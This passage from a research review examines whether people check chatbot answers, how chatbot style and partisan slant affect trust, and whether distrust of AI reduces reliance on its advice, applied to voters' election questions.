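Evidence on visits to official sites is weaker because it comes from surveys. The Reuters Institute's *how public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that people who use online platforms to check suspect information often name official sources, including government websites. But the question covered only information that people already suspected, so it doesn't measure how many voters look up a deadline that seems plausible.

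### Checking without catching the error

Yazan and colleagues' participants were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They had few clues that an answer was wrong, since the right and wrong answers looked alike and came with similar links. Some participants checked far more often than others, but how often people checked hardly varied by question.

Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate either. The researchers chose questions on which websites conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a search could easily confirm the chatbot's mistake. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a later study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites list the elephants as first.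 Election offices publish registration deadlines in one authoritative place, so looking one up there should work much better.

The paper suggests consulting another AI source as an alternative way to check an answer, but its figures give little support to this advice. People who often used other AI sources were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used them more than usual. Frequent users may simply be better at answering this kind of question. When the chatbot was wrong, using other AI sources had no detectable benefit.

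Participants who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside pages and wrote to the chatbot more. Some of them were in effect asking the chatbot to check its own answers. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing trust shaped their checking. However, the researchers measured trust after the six questions, when those who checked had already seen the chatbot contradicted several times, so checking may have caused some of the low trust.

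### A friendly chatbot and a verification button

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a more conversational chatbot makes people believe false health advice, and whether a chance to verify the advice counteracts this. The 477 participants, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, each picked a sample question and received a reply containing false claims. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State, where Sundar works, one of these claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

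The conversation followed a script, so everyone saw the same false information. According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the conversational version of the assistant greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The other version did none of this. Both left the false claims on the screen for about eight seconds.

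Liao and Sundar also randomly gave each participant one of four ways to verify the information:

| Condition | What participants could do | Belief in the false claims |
|---|---|---|
| No option | Nothing | The baseline |
| Cue only | See a cue but not act on it | About the same as the baseline |
| Required check | Continue only after pressing a button | Lower |
| Optional check | Press the button or skip it | Lower among those who pressed it |

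McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, whereas Век describes it as a verification button that did not work. On either account, thinking about checking was not enough to change what people believed. The working buttons opened a verification website, modelled on human fact-checking, that showed participants whether evidence supported the assistant's claims. Those who used it found the claims much less credible and trusted the assistant less.

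Of the 122 people who were free to choose, 61 pressed the button to check the answer. Given the size of the group, the true share could be from about 41% to 59%. Voters would probably check less often, because they have to find the right page themselves, while the participants needed only one click. However, the participants were not deciding whether to treat their own cancer with ginger, and people may take more care when a mistake would affect them.

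The required check provides better evidence of how checking affects people than the optional one, because people were randomly assigned to it. Those who chose to press the button may have doubted the claims from the start.

Because every participant saw false information, the experiment cannot show whether the website improved discrimination or only made people warier.

### The negative machine heuristic

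A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves people from weighing evidence. Liao and Sundar's "negative machine heuristic" is the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. People who apply it are slower to take a machine's advice on matters such as their health. A machine that greets them and remembers what they said no longer fits the stereotype, so they apply the heuristic less and trust the machine more.

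The conversational style removed a reason for distrust, but according to Век it did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective. Checking answers affected a separate, favourable stereotype that machines are accurate. This may be why checking lowered trust even though the assistant was just as chatty.

A chatbot's lack of feeling for human emotions is not a very good reason to distrust it on factual questions, because such feeling has no bearing on whether it gives the right registration deadline. A few friendly sentences can win over a voter who distrusts chatbots because they seem cold, but they should not reassure one who knows that chatbots get changed rules wrong.

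The experiment provides stronger evidence that style affected trust than that the heuristic explains the effect. Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random but could only measure what people thought about machines. People who came to trust the assistant for some other reason might also have described it as less mechanical. The conversational version also combined several features, so the typing effect or the memory could have mattered more than the small talk.

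Other experiments on style had different results. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) tested 606 people in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* and found that human-like wording did not significantly change their trust. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that a polite chatbot made people less likely to fall for its errors.

Yazan and colleagues also varied their chatbot's style. A warm version, which opened every answer with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The effect on right answers was almost the same size, so the warm chatbot seems to have made people readier to accept answers in general (a lower criterion, in signal detection terms) rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (worse discrimination). Yazan and colleagues instead treat the effect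 as specific to wrong answers, because the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people opened another source.

### Why fluent answers go unchecked

Even the colder chatbots in these experiments wrote clear, well-formed sentences, and fluency may matter more than friendliness. In a Radboud University study from November 2026, readers who had passed a knowledge quiz rated fluent dialogue with errors about as highly as curt dialogue without them. Most of these readers missed the errors despite their knowledge, apparently because the dialogue was well written.

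Much deeper knowledge does help people catch errors. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise his paper on poetry workshops about environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth points out that a figure like this makes a sentence feel as if somebody has checked it. He caught the error because he had written the paper, which did not look at memory. Few voters know their county's election rules as well as an author knows his own paper.

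These findings suggest that people need something to prompt them to check an answer, because checking takes effort. Yazan and colleagues' participants mostly named intuition, the feeling that an answer sounded wrong. Ryser and colleagues' users likewise recognised most hallucinations by their poor-quality content. A clumsy or contradictory answer prompts readers to check, but a fluent one does not, even when it is false. If developers improve a model's prose faster than its accuracy, people will check a smaller share of its mistakes.

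No experiment described here tests the full link between how an answer is written and whether people check it. The Radboud readers rated dialogue, but nobody recorded whether they would have looked anything up. In the logs, many people check everything or nothing, and a prompt can make little difference to either group. A direct test would be to show people the same false answer in either fluent or clumsy prose and record who opens a source.

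The best evidence from an election partly supports the mechanism. Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, showed 1,417 Germans AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to say they would verify an answer. People who already doubted an answer were more likely to say so. Whether an answer was true and what it was about also affected people's choices, which suggests that some of the false answers looked suspicious. But the experiment measured only people's intentions to verify answers.

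Highly credible sources made people less likely to want to check. Similarly, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found in a large experiment that links raised people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong. Voters who see a link to an election office may therefore trust the answer without opening the link. This does little harm if the page supports the answer, and it is reasonable to trust a government source more than a stranger's blog. But if the page doesn't support the answer, readers may wrongly credit the chatbot's claim with the page's authority.

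### What a check is worth

The value of checking a registration deadline depends on how long the check takes, how likely an error is and how much harm acting on it would do. In Gardner's October sample, 5.9% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. That figure covers more than deadlines, but it gives a rough estimate of the chance of a harmful error. Finding the date on an election office's site might take three minutes. Illingworth estimates that his own check, asking for the original source of a claim, takes about two.

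If 1,000 voters each spent three minutes checking, they would use 50 hours and catch about 59 harmful errors, or one for every 51 minutes of work. Checking is therefore worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than 51 minutes to avoid losing their vote, which includes anyone willing to travel to a polling station and queue for an hour.

A faster check can be worse value if it misses more errors. Suppose asking a second chatbot takes one minute. On the Arizona question, a voter with the wrong answer who then tried one of the other five models at random would have had only a one-in-five chance of getting a different answer. With that rate, the two checks compare as follows:

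| Check | Minutes per check | Harmful errors caught per 1,000 checks | Minutes spent per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election office's site | 3 | 59 | 51 |
| Second chatbot | 1 | 12 | 85 |

Different models made the same mistakes unusually often on the Arizona question. If a second chatbot exposed more than a third of errors, checking with it would catch more errors per minute than checking the official site. But it would only show the voter that the two answers conflict, and the voter would still have to go to the election office to find out which is right.

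Whether an answer is worth checking also depends on the voter's plans. Someone who intends to register this evening loses nothing if the chatbot gives a deadline that is a week too late. But if the answer is that the deadline has passed, they should still check it, because a false answer of that kind, like those about Nevada in 2024, could make them give up.

The calculation also depends on voters knowing how often chatbots are wrong. Those who judge by the errors they have noticed will probably underestimate the error rate, and a fluent answer may keep them from considering the chance of error at all. Knowing in general that chatbots hallucinate doesn't solve this, because voters have to remember it while reading a date that looks right.

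### What may differ in elections

Neither Liao and Sundar nor the Radboud researchers used election content. Election answers should be easier to check, because a registration deadline is on an official website and takes no expertise to read, whereas testing a claim about cancer can mean weighing medical studies. But voters have less to prompt them to check. The claim about ginger conflicts with what most people know about cancer, while a deadline that is wrong by a week doesn't conflict with anything they know.

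Some voters may also avoid the county election website for partisan reasons, such as a belief that county officials rig elections. But even these voters have a reason to check it for deadlines and identification rules, because the officials will apply the rules they publish. Distrust is a bigger obstacle when the question is whether the office counted the votes honestly, since the office is then a party to the dispute.

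Voters have no equivalent of the election office for checking claims about candidates' records and policies. A candidate's own website is a good source for what the candidate promises, but a poor one for judging whether an opponent's attack is fair. Voters have to choose whom to believe, and their loyalties can affect that choice. Yazan and colleagues cite research showing that people tend not to check results that confirm what they already believe. A voter with this habit would look up a chatbot's claim that their favourite candidate had missed key votes, but accept the same claim about the opponent. As a result, they would catch more errors that hurt their own side than errors that help it.

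## Whether people who distrust AI discount what it tells them

Voters who suspect that a chatbot favours the other party have a more specific reason to doubt it than a general warning about mistakes gives them. To test how much this suspicion matters, He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Both changed Americans' trust in political news, largely regardless of the user's own politics.

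### Fact-checkers from the other side

The left-leaning bot searched outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, while the right-leaning bot searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also instructed each bot to reflect its side's principles and to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible. Every first reply began with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The researchers did not tell participants which way the bots leaned but showed them examples of the outlets each bot used.

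In the first experiment, 412 American adults rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". They then asked one bot about four of the headlines and the other bot about the rest, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 adults chose one bot and used it for all eight headlines. Most liberals (89%) chose the left-leaning bot, and most conservatives (64%) chose the right-leaning one.

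The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale:

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced people's trust in the headline about as much as a right verdict increased it. People were harder to mislead about false headlines. In the first experiment, a wrong verdict raised trust in a false headline by a little over half as much as a right verdict lowered it. In the second, it raised trust by about a third as much.

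The bots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the bot and the type of headline. They nearly always gave the same verdict on the same headline, so the wrong verdicts came from a limited set of headlines that may have been unusual. Nobody rated the headlines a second time without using a bot, so rating them twice may have caused some of the change, though it is unlikely to explain why trust rose after "True" and fell after "False".

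To measure political distance, He and colleagues asked participants to place themselves and each bot on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A slightly liberal person who thought a bot was moderate was one point from it. They also measured how far each headline was from the participant's politics, using a separate group's ratings of which party the headline would help.

Participants' distance from the bot mattered mainly when a true headline favoured the other side. The coefficients from the first experiment imply that each extra point of distance from the bot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 for a true headline four points from the participant's own position, but made almost no difference for a true headline one point away. Distance from the bot did not affect how much the bots lowered trust in false headlines.

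The results do not fit simple party loyalty, even for true headlines that favoured the other side. For these headlines, bots that participants placed at a moderate political distance from themselves raised trust more than distant bots did, but close and distant bots did not differ significantly. The second experiment did not find this pattern, but it had little chance of doing so because most participants had chosen a bot that shared their politics.

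He and colleagues suggest that people overlook the slant because they tend to see machines as objective. Another possibility is that the citations helped, since a conservative who got an answer from the left-leaning bot might also have seen a Reuters fact-check that supported it. A partisan chatbot with no such sources might have less influence on the other side.

The results resemble those of earlier research on human fact-checkers. Martel and Rand, whom He and colleagues cite, found that warning labels influenced even people who distrusted the fact-checkers behind them.

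### Preferring human advice but following AI

Investment experiments give people a stronger reason to act on their distrust, because bad advice can cost them money. In November 2026, City St George's, University of London, reported three experiments in which more than 1,250 people made investment decisions for real money. Most preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced their decisions about as much, regardless of how much trust they had expressed.

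Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes had already presented two experiments from the same university, which appear to be the first two of the three. According to Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, 138 people played an investment game for 32 rounds and 578 people played one for 26. In each round they chose an investment, received advice from a human or an AI, and made a final choice. The researchers then calculated the "weight of advice":

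weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (advice − first choice)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. For example, if someone first invests £200, hears a recommendation of £300 and finally invests £243, they have given the advice a weight of 0.43. The average weight in the first experiment was also 0.43, and the weights for AI and human advice did not differ detectably.

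An average of 0.43 can describe people who always move a little under halfway towards the advice, or people who adopt it completely in 43% of rounds and ignore it in the rest. The difference matters for voters because they either believe the date they're given for a registration deadline or don't, and can't move partway towards it.

The preference for human advisers was also weak. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average was 56.8, so most participants had little distrust to act on. Mild scepticism about AI therefore made little difference, but participants with strong preferences did give more weight to the adviser they preferred. Musso (2024), a conference abstract with the same title, reports the same exception across all 716 participants.

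Musso suggests that stating a preference between advisers requires comparing them, whereas taking advice does not. People in the game have only one adviser at a time, so someone who would rather ask an accountant may still think that an AI's advice is better than none. People's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. Polls on whether voters would rather get information from a chatbot or a person may therefore reveal little about what voters do with a chatbot's answer.

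Several other studies also found a gap between what people think of an adviser and how much they follow it. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Most participants chose a human professional when they could, yet people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites earlier work by Himmelstein and Budescu in which a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used it.

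People can be influenced by a chatbot they distrust, but they can also trust one without being influenced by it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but their donations did not differ across the three conditions.

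### When people did discount AI

In four experiments with 3,600 Americans, however, Stradi and Verdickt (2024, *Man vs. Machine*) found that investors responded less to an analyst's forecast when the analyst had used AI, because they found the forecast less credible. A forecast may give readers little to judge except its source, whereas a chatbot can support its answer with reasons. That might explain why distrust had more effect here than in the other financial experiments, but nobody has tested this by varying only the reasons.

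A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* found that people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. When they only evaluated advice as bystanders, they considered AI advice equally good. This suggests that distrust does not disappear when people face a real decision, and that surveys of people who are not facing one could understate their reluctance to follow AI advice.

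The findings conflict partly because researchers measure different things. The meta-analysis concerns preferences, and Musso's experiments show that people can prefer humans yet use both kinds of advice equally. But Stradi and Verdickt measured changes in belief, so their result is a real exception.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

People can also protect themselves from a bad adviser by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI changes how willing people are to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write that they did not know.

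Some participants had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, an LLM that almost always got these questions wrong. The researchers chose obscure details because few people write about them online. Participants could query the model live in the first experiment, but saw answers it had given earlier in the later ones.

The published methods do not mention telling participants how reliable the AI was. Participants never saw the model's name, so they could not draw on its reputation. Because the researchers did not measure how much participants trusted AI, they cannot compare sceptics with other participants.

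When no money depended on accuracy, 27.5% of people's answers were right without AI, and 9.2% were right with access to its bad advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

In three of the experiments, the researchers also offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. The fourth of the five experiments repeated this rule with every question:

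| Condition | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available, no money | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, money | 16% | 8% | 76% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting right answers and refusals. Under the payment rule, participants without AI would have lost about 3 cents on average, and those with AI about 36 cents. Both groups could have avoided any loss by leaving all six questions blank.

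People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake, and they gave more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no sign of this. Money increased refusals by similar amounts with and without AI, though people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

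In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as an AI summary appears above search results. Without money at stake, 1% of participants' responses were refusals, compared with 35% among people who saw no AI answer, and 7% were right, compared with 27%. People who distrust chatbots can avoid asking them questions, but that doesn't protect them from an answer that appears anyway.

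Real chatbots would do better on many of these questions. The researchers found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently answered five of the six correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a bad answer but don't measure how often they will get one.

### Why distrust may not reduce reliance

One explanation is that people judge a specific answer by whether it sounds sensible, and set aside their general distrust of AI if it does. Another is that people with no answer of their own have nothing to compare with the chatbot's, however little they trust it. A third is that following advice is reasonable when the adviser is usually right, even though this sometimes means accepting an error.

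These explanations predict different behaviour from a sceptical voter:

| Explanation | Unfamiliar local race | Question on which the voter has a view |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust is set aside | Follows the chatbot as readily as anyone else | Follows the chatbot as readily as anyone else |
| The answer fills a gap | Follows the chatbot | Keeps their own view |
| Following a good adviser is reasonable | Follows the chatbot, but with less confidence | Changes their mind only if they think the chatbot is more reliable than they are |

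The last row follows from probability theory. Suppose a voter wants to know whether a council candidate voted to close a library. The voter thinks their own answer has a chance p of being right, and that the chatbot is right with probability a. If the chatbot disagrees, and its errors are unrelated to the voter's, the chance that the voter was right becomes:

p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

| Voter's confidence beforehand | If they think the chatbot is right 60% of the time | If they think it is right 90% of the time |
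|---|---|---|
| 50% (no idea) | 40% | 10% |
| 70% | 61% | 21% |
| 95% | 93% | 68% |

If they have no idea of the answer, both the sceptic, who thinks the chatbot is right 60% of the time, and the more trusting voter should side with it, though the sceptic should be less sure. Distrust changes the choice only in the middle row, where only the trusting voter abandons their own view. So in an unfamiliar local race, a sceptic could fully account for their distrust and still believe the chatbot. Distrust would protect them only if it led them to look up the answer or leave that race blank.

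This arithmetic applies to questions of fact. A chatbot can't be right or wrong in the same way about which candidate a voter should prefer, because that depends on what the voter cares about.

### How well each explanation fits

Some people seem to set aside their distrust of AI when it advises them, but others don't. In Merkle's study, most participants chose a human adviser, but people followed ChatGPT's advice more. The Saarland interviewee who disliked AI still took a chatbot's voting advice at face value. Fluent writing may contribute, as it apparently did when Radboud readers missed errors in well-written dialogue. By contrast, Musso's participants with strong preferences did not use human and AI advice equally, and Stradi and Verdickt's investors discounted forecasts made with AI.

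*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) supports this explanation more strongly. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was not detectably weaker when the researchers gave participants a specific reason for suspicion, by presenting it as a bank's chatbot and disclosing that the bank had an interest in the choice.

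The gap explanation fits Marcoccia and colleagues' results best, though not completely. In their fourth experiment, when no money was at stake, AI raised the share of wrong answers from 40% to 87%, an increase of 47 percentage points. Refusals fell by 30 points, so filling gaps could explain at most 30 points of the increase. Right answers fell by the other 17 points, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly. Many of those lost answers may have been guesses, though, since in the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI reported low confidence on average.

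The bots in He and colleagues' experiments also did more than fill gaps, because participants had already rated every headline before using one. But rating a headline on first sight is not the same as having a settled view. The effect of political distance on true headlines that favoured the other side suggests that the source matters more when a claim conflicts with what people already think, though the effect was small and appeared in only one of the two experiments.

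The third explanation roughly predicts that pattern. He and colleagues also cite Horne and Nevo, who attribute people's acceptance of wrong warning labels to a sensible habit of trusting labels, which are usually right. People can likewise learn from experience that a chatbot is a bad adviser. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who found out whether their answers were right came to rely much less on the model that was always wrong.

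Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation for their results because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether it was sensible to follow the advice depends on what participants had reason to believe. They had no feedback and, judging by the published methods, no warning. Someone used to a chatbot that is right nine times in ten could reasonably expect the same from an unnamed AI. This makes participants' behaviour less strange, though it does not excuse giving up an answer they remembered from the film.

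Other evidence suggests that people are not very good at judging how far to follow an adviser. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and others worse, and some were overconfident or reported their confidence unreliably. Participants did not adjust enough for these differences. Greubel and colleagues' result also fits poorly with the third explanation, because a reasonable person should give less weight to an adviser with a stake in the outcome.

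For an unfamiliar local race, the second and third explanations seem sufficient. The voter doesn't already have an answer and has learned from everyday experience that chatbots are mostly right. But that experience comes largely from easier questions, and the audits found more errors on local ones.

The evidence is less clear for questions on which the voter already has a view. Strong distrust probably helps people keep that view, but they may become less sure of it. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on a 440-person experiment in which people were less confident after advice labelled as AI contradicted their judgement. Confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice. A voter might therefore dismiss a chatbot's claim about a candidate and still become less sure of their choice. Measures such as weight of advice would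 not detect this, because the voter's final answer is the same as the first.

### Disliking AI and knowing that it hallucinates

None of these experiments directly tests whether knowing about hallucinations makes people rely on chatbots less. He and colleagues measured how far participants thought a bot's politics were from their own, which is closer to suspicion of bias than of error. Musso measured a preference for human advisers, which could come from wanting someone accountable. A person can dislike AI because it threatens jobs or privacy and still expect it to get dates right.

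Knowledge of AI and distrust of it may have opposite effects on how much people heed what it tells them. In Stradi and Verdickt's experiments, investors who knew more about AI responded more to forecasts made with it. This is only weak evidence, because AI literacy covers much more than hallucinations, and people who know about AI may also like it more. But it is a reason not to assume that the people in a survey who distrust AI are the best informed about it.

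Knowing where chatbots fail could help when a general dislike of AI does not. In the library example, a voter who dislikes AI but has no other answer should still side with the chatbot, while one who knows that chatbots often get local candidates' records wrong has a reason to look up the council's minutes instead. Marcoccia and colleagues propose testing whether teaching people how and when LLMs fail would make them more willing to say "I don't know".
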